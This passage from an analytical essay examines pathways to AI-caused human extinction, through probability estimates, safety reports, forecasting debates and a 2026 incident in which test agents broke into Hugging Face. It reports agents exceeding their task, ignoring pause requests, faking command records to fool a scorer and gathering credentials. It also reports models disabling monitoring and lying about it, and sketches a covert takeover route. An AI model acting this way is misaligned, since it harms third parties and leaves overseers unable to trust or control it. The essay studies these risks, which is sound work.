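He divided the 22% into 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for later ones that AI builds. By "most people" he meant more than half. By his figures, about half of takeovers would kill most people (11 ÷ 22), and the other 9 percentage points of mass death would have other causes. The list has no estimate for the death of everyone. He warned that the numbers were rough guesses and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

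Greenblatt estimated the chance of extinction, which he defined as the death of every human within 300 years of a takeover and because of it. All his figures assume a takeover has already happened.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically altered | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | Not given | 5% |
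| All causes together | Not given | About 25% |

He expects about 50% of people to die on average. Half of that comes from the 25% chance that everyone dies. The rest comes from the other 75% of cases, in which he expects an average of about 35% of people to die.

He counts people as dead if an AI has changed them beyond recognition against their will, but not if they agreed to have their minds copied into computers. He would therefore not call it extinction if everyone agreed to be copied and no living human beings were left.

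The figure for industrial expansion depends heavily on the disputed premise that an AI would have at least a small motive to spare people. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a motive, from the AI's own concern or from trade, at 85%, and the chance that it would not be enough at 15%. The chance that people are spared is therefore 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, which leaves a 28% chance that they are not. He lowers this to about 25% because some AI systems might not want rapid expansion. A reader on Redwood Research's site agreed with the form of the argument but could not put the chance of such a motive above 10–15%. The table shows how much this lower estimate changes the figure if everything else stays the same.

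| Chance that the AI has a motive to spare people | Chance that the motive is missing or not enough |
|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 28% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 10–15% (the reader) | 87–92% |

Greenblatt's view has also changed. In the discussion of Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill over 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that this would include everyone, which made extinction about 33% likely. He later reduced the 50% to about 20%, so his estimate for extinction could be no higher than that. After publishing his notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to 35%, and the chance that it causes something effectively like extinction to 25%. He did not give a new total, but it would be about a third if his other estimates stayed the same.

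Both men say that these differences hardly affect how seriously they take the danger, since a takeover would be terrible even if everyone survived. The differences matter more for a claim about extinction. Multiplying Christiano's 22% chance of takeover by Greenblatt's original 25% chance of extinction afterwards gives a 5.5% chance of extinction. If takeover were certain to kill everyone, the chance would be 22%.

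News reports often blur the distinction between killing most people and killing everyone. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, quoted Christiano's 2023 estimate of a 10–20% chance of a takeover with "many" or "most" humans dead. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) listed him among those supporting a warning of extinction, but quoted him as saying "Most people could die".

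Christiano has since become more worried about how soon a takeover could happen. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of human control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to a Turkish news report, Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* (2026). In three public lectures in November, reproduced in Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he described a takeover as AI systems "call[ing] the shots" as humans do today, with any one person as powerless against them as against the US military. He thought the chance of this would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way.

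He was more cautious about deaths, and thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during a takeover, or soon afterwards if people could not keep their environment habitable. He also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. When he defined takeover and described its risks in the opening lecture, he did not estimate the chance that it would kill everyone.

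## Which steps have been seen in real AI systems?

Existing AI systems can provide evidence about earlier steps in a pathway to extinction, but nobody can yet observe what a superintelligence would do with people it had defeated. Some systems have ignored the limits of their tasks, worked together without permission and disguised what they were doing. There is much weaker evidence that AI can help a beginner make a virus, and hardly any that machines could keep themselves running without human workers.

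### The International AI Safety Reports

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) is the first edition of a regular scientific review that governments supported after attending the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England. In it, 96 experts said that pathways from loss of control to catastrophe had "only been laid out in broad strokes". They also compared the danger with computer viruses, which have long spread in huge numbers without bringing down the internet, so software can escape control without causing a catastrophe.

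Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the review, signed the extinction statement in 2023. His group largely agreed with Cristianini's complaint, made less than two years earlier, that the signatories had not explained how extinction would happen.

The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), came out in February 2026. Its section on loss of control no longer contains the phrase about broad strokes, but it lists "a lack of detailed threat modelling" among the main gaps in the evidence. Threat modelling means working out step by step how a harm could happen.

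Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. The systems would need to be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and operate in a setting that gave them the opportunity. They found early signs of several of the abilities needed to undermine control, mostly in laboratory tests.

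| Ability | What researchers observed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evading oversight | Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated monitoring, then gave false accounts of what they had done | The monitoring was not real, and models that tried such things usually failed in basic ways or got caught |
| Recognising a test | Models wrote in their reasoning that a task might be a test | It is unclear how far this would help a model escape control in practice |
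| Working alone for a long time | Agents reliably completed some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour | They lost track of longer tasks and often could not get past unexpected obstacles |
| Surviving a shutdown | One model copied what it took to be its own code to a new server | Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers |

The experts concluded that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, because loss of control would require a system to combine several of these abilities over a long period in the real world. They also warned that tests had become less reliable, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Five months later, a group of AI agents combined several of these abilities in an attack on a real company.

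### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full capabilities. An experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the activity.

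OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents left more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is the Redwood Research analyst who estimated how many people would die after a takeover.

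The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve. OpenAI's models had never found a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected an automatic scorer to check their methods too. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Earlier reports had said they were looking for answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check their methods, so the attack could not have improved their results.

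Some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning but continued because it might help with the task. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and a different agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline.

The agents also worked together well. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results might help the group. The group achieved things that no agent could have managed alone, but it was far from fully coordinated. OpenAI described agents that got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause.

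In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The trials were small, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But people use the same records to find out what an agent has done, so a method that fools the scorer could mislead them too.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and login details that might be useful to the group. This resembles the power-seeking on the Center for AI Safety's list, which Hendrycks and Mazeika called speculative in 2022.

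### How far does the attack support a pathway to extinction?

The attack was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped the tests and isolated the main model. The agents did not control any weapons, laboratories or factories, and they showed no sign of trying to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". RAND's researchers thought an AI would need to intend extinction to cause it in their scenarios, and the attack provides no evidence of such an intention.

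It does support a different concern, that an AI could do serious damage while pursuing an ordinary goal. Soares and ÓhÉigeartaigh both describe an AI that kills people because their survival does not matter to its plans. The agents in July likewise harmed a company that had nothing to do with their test. But breaking into a company's computers falls far short of making the planet uninhabitable. A system that ignores rules about computer access might also still refuse to kill people.

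The conditions were also unusual. The agents' job was to break into software, some of their tasks were impossible, and the most active agents used an exceptionally large amount of computing for reasoning. OpenAI said that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

Their investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and covered only about a week of activity. They had so many long transcripts that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents were often unreliable. The data was missing a small part of the studied agents' communication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators said that the text notes any removal important to their conclusions.

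The attack was unusually large, but not the only case of its kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did things their users did not want, escaped the systems meant to contain them during tests, or made up results.

One of the three investigators has since described how similar behaviour might lead to a takeover. Agents could hide inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and recruit newer models as the company built them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gradually gain control of the company. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same AI systems. This account is more concrete than most about how a takeover would begin, and the July attack makes its first steps easier to believe.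 The later steps are still a forecast, and the account ends with the seizure of power without explaining why people would die.

### Were there warning signs?

The last question on the checklist is what people could observe along the way. In this case, they saw several signs before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some and failed to act on others. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

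| Date in 2026 | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise what the messages meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
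| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made an internal service crash | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know; Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm revealed suspicious activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them with the attack |

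The June alarm came two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's staff investigated it and found that the agents were using an improvised message board. They confirmed that the activity was real and could have asked for the test to stop, but they did not see how serious the activity was. In Gwern's story, by contrast, officials lose their chance to act because they are still checking for a false alarm.

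This makes it more plausible that people could miss an early step in a pathway to extinction. It is weaker evidence that they would miss later steps, since an AI building weapons or buying up factories would be much harder to dismiss as a technical problem. OpenAI also responded once it understood the attack, delaying some of its largest training runs and putting more computing power into monitoring its agents' written reasoning.

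### Can AI help a beginner make a virus?

In several scenarios, including *AI 2027*, engineered disease kills most people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether AI helps with the practical work. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of the usual safety filters.

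The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the group without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results suggested that AI gave some help. People who had it did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues later combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely.

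The range is wide because few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had really raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. The result is therefore evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

The trial is also less alarming than some other tests. Bengio and colleagues noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. Hong and colleagues suggest that a model may answer expert questions well but not help a beginner much, because a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

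The trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did not carry out the tasks as one continuous project. A trained scientist using AI, or an AI with its own robotic laboratory, might achieve far more. Even a much better result for AI would have concerned only making a virus, not the harder problem RAND identified of reaching communities that isolate themselves.

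### Could machines keep themselves running?

To kill everyone, an AI would have to keep running without human workers, at least until everyone was dead. This is one of RAND's four requirements, and the Hugging Face attack provides no evidence that any system can meet it. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI maintained, and many of them stopped on 12 July when their runs ended.

Some parts of industry already need few people. The Japanese company Fanuc has long had factory halls where robots build other robots for weeks without staff. In modern chip factories, machines on overhead rails carry silicon between tools. Solar farms can produce electricity for months with little attention. But people still supply Fanuc's parts, repair the chip-making tools and replace equipment at solar farms. Chip factories also depend on specialised firms in many countries for machines and chemicals, and on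 miners for raw materials.

An AI could manage without new chips for a while. If 5% of its chips failed each year (an invented figure) and nobody replaced them, it would still have 60% after ten years (0.95^10) but only 8% after 50 years (0.95^50). Its power supply would probably fail much sooner, since most power stations need people to deliver fuel and repair equipment.

The longer the killing takes, the more automation the AI needs. If a disease and a short search for survivors killed everyone within a year, a stock of spare parts and a few protected power stations might be enough. If survivors held out on remote islands for decades, the AI would need factories to replace its chips and robots, and mines and transport to supply those factories. No industry today can do all of that without people.

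### The checkpoints in the Noema essay

In a 2023 essay for Noema magazine, *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers used this dependence on people to argue that extinction by AI should not be a global priority. They accepted that a superintelligent AI might one day cause extinction but thought it extremely unlikely. They expected people to have plenty of warning because several things, which they called "checkpoints", would have to happen first.

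Richards and colleagues started from the ways one species drives another to extinction: competing for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing the environment. They found that AI was doing none of these, and looked at what would have to change for it to do so.

| Checkpoint | Why it matters | Passed so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines run the whole supply chain, including mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and internet cables | AI would no longer need people | No; machines do some of the work, but people are still essential |
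| AI gains independent control of weapons of mass destruction | AI could kill huge numbers of people | Not as far as anyone has made public; the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 to keep nuclear decisions in human hands |
| AI's infrastructure expands | AI would use more energy and could do more damage to the climate | It is expanding fast, but people decide to build it |

The supply chain checkpoint is the most useful because it names specific industries that people can watch. But governments that waited until every industry on the list ran by itself might act too late, since an AI that already controlled most of them could stop people from interfering. The essay partly allows for this by treating each major step towards full automation as a chance to intervene.

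The checkpoint for infrastructure is much vaguer. AI companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, but the essay sets no level at which this growth should cause alarm, so nobody can say whether the world has passed the checkpoint.

Richards and colleagues also considered whether an AI could persuade people to build power stations or use weapons on its behalf. They recommended teaching people to recognise manipulation, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. This defence looks less reassuring now that Hackenburg and colleagues have found that people could barely tell when an AI was giving them false information.

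One of their examples counts against them. They point out that less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones, and mention the plants that spread in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, and probably helped to cause a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere. The example shows, as they intended, that intelligence does not decide such events. But it also shows that a species can destroy others without hunting them or meaning them any harm, which is how Critch's automated firms would kill people.

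A published reply to the essay accepted that AI needs people now, but argued that this might not last, whether the change took 15 years or 150. Competing countries have reasons to give AI more authority over their infrastructure. The reply also challenged the idea that an AI would protect people because it needed them. Richards and colleagues had compared this need to humans' need for oxygen from plants. According to the reply, people would then survive only as a resource for machines that had taken control of their future.

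The reply's other main objection was that people might not notice the checkpoints, because a superintelligent AI could hide its aims for years. The Hugging Face attack only partly supports this. People did overlook important signs, but the agents were not patient or careful, and they crashed an internal service a week before the attack. The reply's writer also admitted they could not describe a thousand-step plan by which an AI could destroy humanity, and argued instead that a much more intelligent system would probably find a weakness.

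The essay's checkpoints concern factories, weapons and data centres, so none of them covers what happened in July, when the agents found one another, divided up the work and attacked an outside company using only software. A list written today would need an earlier checkpoint for AI systems coordinating without permission, which has already happened.

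## Must those who warn of extinction describe how it would happen?

Cristianini argued that people who warn of extinction should explain how it would happen. The writer who replied to Richards and colleagues could not describe a plan by which an AI would destroy humanity, but did not think this weakened the warning. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, many more people began discussing the question.

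### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini's Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10% chance within the next decade.

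People soon combined Hubinger's figure with Coxon's date. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) put the chance at more than 10% by the 2030 football World Cup. Hubinger's figure covered a period ending in 2036, and Coxon's warning about the end of the decade contained no figure.

In a CNN story republished by Scripps News, the reporter also asked how software could kill 8.3 billion people in a decade. Coxon admitted that he needed to work on his answer. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* quotes him as writing, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

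He had been more specific about the companies. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Forlini wanted more detail of this kind, such as projects that regulators could stop, cases in which leaders ignored warning signs, and proposals for new laws. Emails exposing a reckless company would have satisfied much of her request without explaining how humanity would go extinct.

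Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that scientific claims must be ones that people can "prove or disprove". Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, thought appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence were fine in casual conversation, but for legislation he wanted a "chain of physical evidence" and measurable consequences.

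Soares gave some examples, including robots that build more robots and an automated laboratory that makes new organisms, but his argument did not depend on them. He worries about an AI that would not need to seize existing nuclear weapons because it could build its own or invent something more advanced. Explaining why an AI could not seize today's weapons therefore does not answer his concern.

### What would count against the warning?

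Khlaaf's standard is hard to apply to extinction, because waiting to see what happens would settle very little. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction over the next decade at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. If people are still alive in ten years, the first forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it a 99.9% chance. The result favours the second forecaster by a factor of only

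0.999 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11

If everyone died, nobody would be left to check.

The steps before extinction are easier to test. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told CNN that a superintelligent AI could trick a scientist into making and releasing a deadly virus, since many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Xing, who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compared such work to building Lego without instructions. He thought failure was more likely because the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right. He also said that designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but controls on materials and equipment have kept the weapons rare.

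Researchers can investigate this disagreement by measuring how often laboratory work succeeds with an AI's guidance, as Hong and colleagues did with beginners, or by checking whether suppliers notice suspicious orders. No comparable test exists for the claim that a superintelligence would find some way to kill everyone.

Khlaaf made another claim that people can check. She said that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet, so someone had to use a USB drive to introduce Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. The example shows that an AI might need a human helper to reach such a system, and that attackers have reached one before.

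### Predicting that a champion will win

People who consider the details unnecessary often compare a superintelligence to a chess champion. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he did not know what moves Garry Kasparov would make. He was such a weak player that his best guess at the next move would be the same for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, but he could still expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, people might expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing what it would do.

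In chess, this reasoning works well enough to put a number on it. Players have ratings based on their past results, and the usual formula for a player's expected score is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

Here d is the player's lead in rating points. A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A champion rated 2850 has an expected score of about 0.997 against a club member rated 1850, and the formula gives this figure without any information about the moves.

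The prediction depends on several facts about chess, and the table shows what corresponds to them in a contest between AI and humanity.

| What supports the prediction in chess | What corresponds to it |
|---|---|
| A record of many games between strong and weak players | Test results and a few narrow contests, but no earlier struggle for control of the world |
| Fixed rules that both players know completely | Laws of nature that nobody knows completely, and institutions that people can change |
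| Equal pieces at the start | People start with the factories, power stations and armies |
| A champion who wants to win | An AI whose aims nobody knows |
| Checkmate, which defines a win | Takeover, perhaps; the death of every human is a further outcome |

The best candidate for a record is the steady improvement of AI systems. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, recalls that critics once mocked GPT-3 for failing to work out that two trophies and one more make three, which GPT-4 could do. He sees no reason for progress to stop just short of human ability. He also cites research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on very different tests. This suggests that a system that improves at one kind of mental work will improve at most others.

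This is good evidence that AI will outdo people at many tasks. But a chess rating comes from games against opponents who are trying to win, and the AI record consists mostly of exams. The AI contests most like a chess match have been much smaller than a struggle for control of the world. AI beat elite debaters at persuasion in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and a group of agents broke into Hugging Face before people stopped them.

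Pinker, a psychologist, objected that any intelligent system is limited by what it knows about the world, which it can learn only by observation and experiment. A chess player can work out the result of a move by thinking, but an AI that designed a new disease or machine would have to test it, which would take time and equipment and might expose the AI. A more intelligent system might need fewer tests, but nobody knows how many fewer.

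Winning at chess also depends on the starting position. Even a champion cannot win with only a king, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. Soares thinks an AI could start with almost nothing and acquire the factories and weapons it needs, while Xing doubts that intelligence alone would get it past the obstacles. The chess comparison does not help settle this disagreement, because it assumes that both sides start with the same pieces.

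A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* on the forum LessWrong added that one can predict Kasparov's victory only by knowing that he is trying to win. Similarly, one could not infer an AI's aims from its skill. Even an AI that wanted power and got it might not want everyone dead, just as a chess player often wins with many of the opponent's pieces still on the board. So at best the analogy supports a prediction of takeover, but not of what the AI would do next, which is where Soares and Christiano disagree.

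The LessWrong post *The Futility of Intelligence* warns that people use "intelligence" as they once used "magic", to explain anything. It contrasts this with saying that a cheetah will win a race because it is fast, which explains something, since speed indicates how the cheetah wins.

The chess analogy does give one good reason for caution. Someone who expects to lose can refuse to play, and if everyone's life is at stake, even a doubtful expectation of defeat may be reason enough to refuse. But the decision also depends on how likely defeat is and on what people would give up by not building the AI, and the analogy cannot be used to estimate either.

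### One detailed story and many possible routes

Defenders also have a mathematical reason not to rest the warning on a single scenario. Each step they add is another thing that has to happen. Suppose, using invented figures, that a route to extinction has six steps and that each has a 50% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance of the whole route is

0.5^6 = 0.0156, or about 1.6%

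People often judge a story more likely when it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break was. The second group gave a higher probability, although an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break alone. A detailed account of AI killing everyone might persuade people through the same error.

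An improbable story can still be one of many. If ten routes of this kind are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0156)^10 = about 15%

The routes to an AI catastrophe are unlikely to be independent, though. Suppose all ten begin with the same two steps, for example that someone builds an AI with the wrong aims and that people fail to contain it. Those steps have a 25% chance of happening together. Each route then has four further steps of its own, so the total is

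0.25 × (1 − (1 − 0.5^4)^10) = about 12%

However many routes there are, the total can never exceed 25%.

| Number of routes | Chance if the routes are independent | Chance if they share their first two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 15% | 12% |
| 100 | 79% | Just under 25% |

This explains why refuting one scenario often changes little. If a critic shows that one of the ten connected routes is impossible, the total falls only from about 12% to 11%. If the critic instead shows that one of the shared steps has a 25% chance rather than 50%, the total halves to about 6%.

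It also limits how much the defenders gain by naming more weapons. Every route to extinction through takeover includes a late step in which the AI, having won, kills people or lets them die. Greenblatt put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%. If he is right, the chance of extinction by this kind of route can't exceed a quarter of the chance of takeover, however many weapons the AI could use. Detail is therefore most useful when it describes the steps that many routes share.

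Defenders also need some reason to believe in the other routes. The claim that there must be a hundred of them, each with a 1.6% chance, is no better supported than a single story with a made-up probability.

### Vague arguments and useful ones

Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University wrote in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) that safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in "vague and *a priori* terms", meaning that they reason more from general principles than from evidence. Dubber and Lazar object that such arguments show a disaster is conceivable but do not help anyone decide what to do. Governments might then conclude that they can wait for clearer signs.

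Dubber and Lazar offer their own pathway, in which armed forces build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human help. The armed forces design these agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these gives a state power over its rivals. A small country might also set an agent to retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. If people lost control of such an agent, it could copy itself and continue the attack, whereas a rogue tank would soon run out of fuel and ammunition.

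This pathway suggests specific precautions. Governments can try to stop such agents from spreading, develop defences against them, and keep ways to run essential services without computers. Dubber and Lazar considered reliable independent decision-making the least plausible step in the pathway, but the attack on Hugging Face a year after they wrote has made it easier to believe.

But their pathway leads to catastrophe rather than extinction, and they define catastrophe broadly enough to include the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people. They can be more concrete partly because they are explaining a much smaller outcome. Their criticism is also too broad, since they apply it to Kulveit and colleagues, who supported their early steps with evidence about wages, taxes and oil-rich states.

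A specific warning does not guarantee action, either. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* uses pandemics as an example. In 2019, before COVID-19, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations in this and similar reports. By contrast, Coxon's post had little detail but drew far more attention than the earlier reports of AI agents hacking real companies.

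### Do forecasters know something that others don't?

Many people who warn of extinction give a probability instead of a pathway. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think governments should not rely on these probabilities. They argued this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In September 2026 they republished it as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

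They consider three ways to justify a probability.

- A forecaster can count past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened before.
- A forecaster can calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has such a theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it.
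- A forecaster can offer a personal judgement. Without past cases or a theory to support it, Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a guess.

Their main evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) spent months trying to persuade one another, then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

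| Group | Lower quarter of estimates ends at | Middle estimate | Upper quarter begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations and found the same kinds of speculation that anyone might offer. They concluded that the forecasters were not using "any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than other people's.

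A forecaster with a good record on other questions can still be far wrong about very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second might put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Yet by one standard scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better.

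The point about special knowledge is strongest for the last steps of a pathway. AI researchers know more than most people about how systems behave in training, but epidemiologists are better placed to judge whether a disease could reach every island. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports Marcus' complaint that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they expect the fatal event to occur.

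Benthall (2026) argues in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that if AI helps someone make a deadly virus, the virus is the direct danger, so anyone worried about it should also ask for better public health systems. The essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, likewise says that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that useful precautions are readily available. This advice works best when a person misuses AI in a known way. An AI that could choose among several weapons might avoid the one people had guarded against, though each safeguard would leave it fewer choices.

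Narayanan and Kapoor go further than their evidence allows when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted policies that also help if it is high.

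### The danger of publishing details

Someone who knew a workable way to kill everyone would have a good reason not to publish it. Even Dubber and Lazar, who ask for more concrete arguments, added a footnote to discourage readers from using their description to build an agent at home.

The concern that details could help an attacker applies mostly to instructions, and a pathway can be specific without them. It is therefore rarely a good reason to leave out why everyone would die. It may be one if the explanation itself would show an attacker which defences to avoid.

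In such cases, experts can review the evidence in private. A US advisory board faced a similar problem in 2011, when it asked two teams studying bird flu to publish their results without the full methods. It accepted revised versions the following year. The public could know what the teams had found while specialists argued about how much of the rest to release.

If people who warn of extinction keep the pathway secret, outsiders cannot check their argument, and someone with no pathway could claim to be hiding one. A government that relied on secret evidence would need reviewers who did not work for AI companies or already agree with the warning.

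### What do concern, a number and a law each require?

Concern requires the least evidence, but it does require some. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would believe them if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. There is more evidence for concern about AI, since companies are trying to build superintelligence and researchers have seen existing systems deceive people and work together without permission. Business Today reports a disagreement between two contributors to MIT Technology Review. One saw no realistic way for today's AI to kill everyone, while the other noted that AI had already made some once-speculative dangers more plausible. Both can be right, and the second point is enough to justify research on the danger.

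The number of lives at stake also lowers the standard for concern. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would mean 830,000 deaths on average, enough to justify a good deal of research and monitoring. But the same multiplication can make almost any invented danger seem urgent. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. One still needs a reason to think the chance is as high as 1 in 10,000.

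Anyone who gives a numerical estimate should also state the outcome and date it refers to, which would have prevented the confusion over Hubinger's figure. They should give separate chances for takeover and for nobody surviving it, and say what they assume people will do about the danger. A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that the chance of an asteroid ending humanity depends on whether anyone tries to divert it. Doing nothing is much harder to define for AI, because companies already try to make their products controllable.

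*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project whose AI forecasters also estimate the chance that AI will cause smaller disasters, from a thousand deaths to the death of 10% of humanity. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, which might help them judge the forecasts of larger ones. However, an AI that hid its aims until it was powerful, as in *AI 2027*, might cause few small disasters before a very large one.

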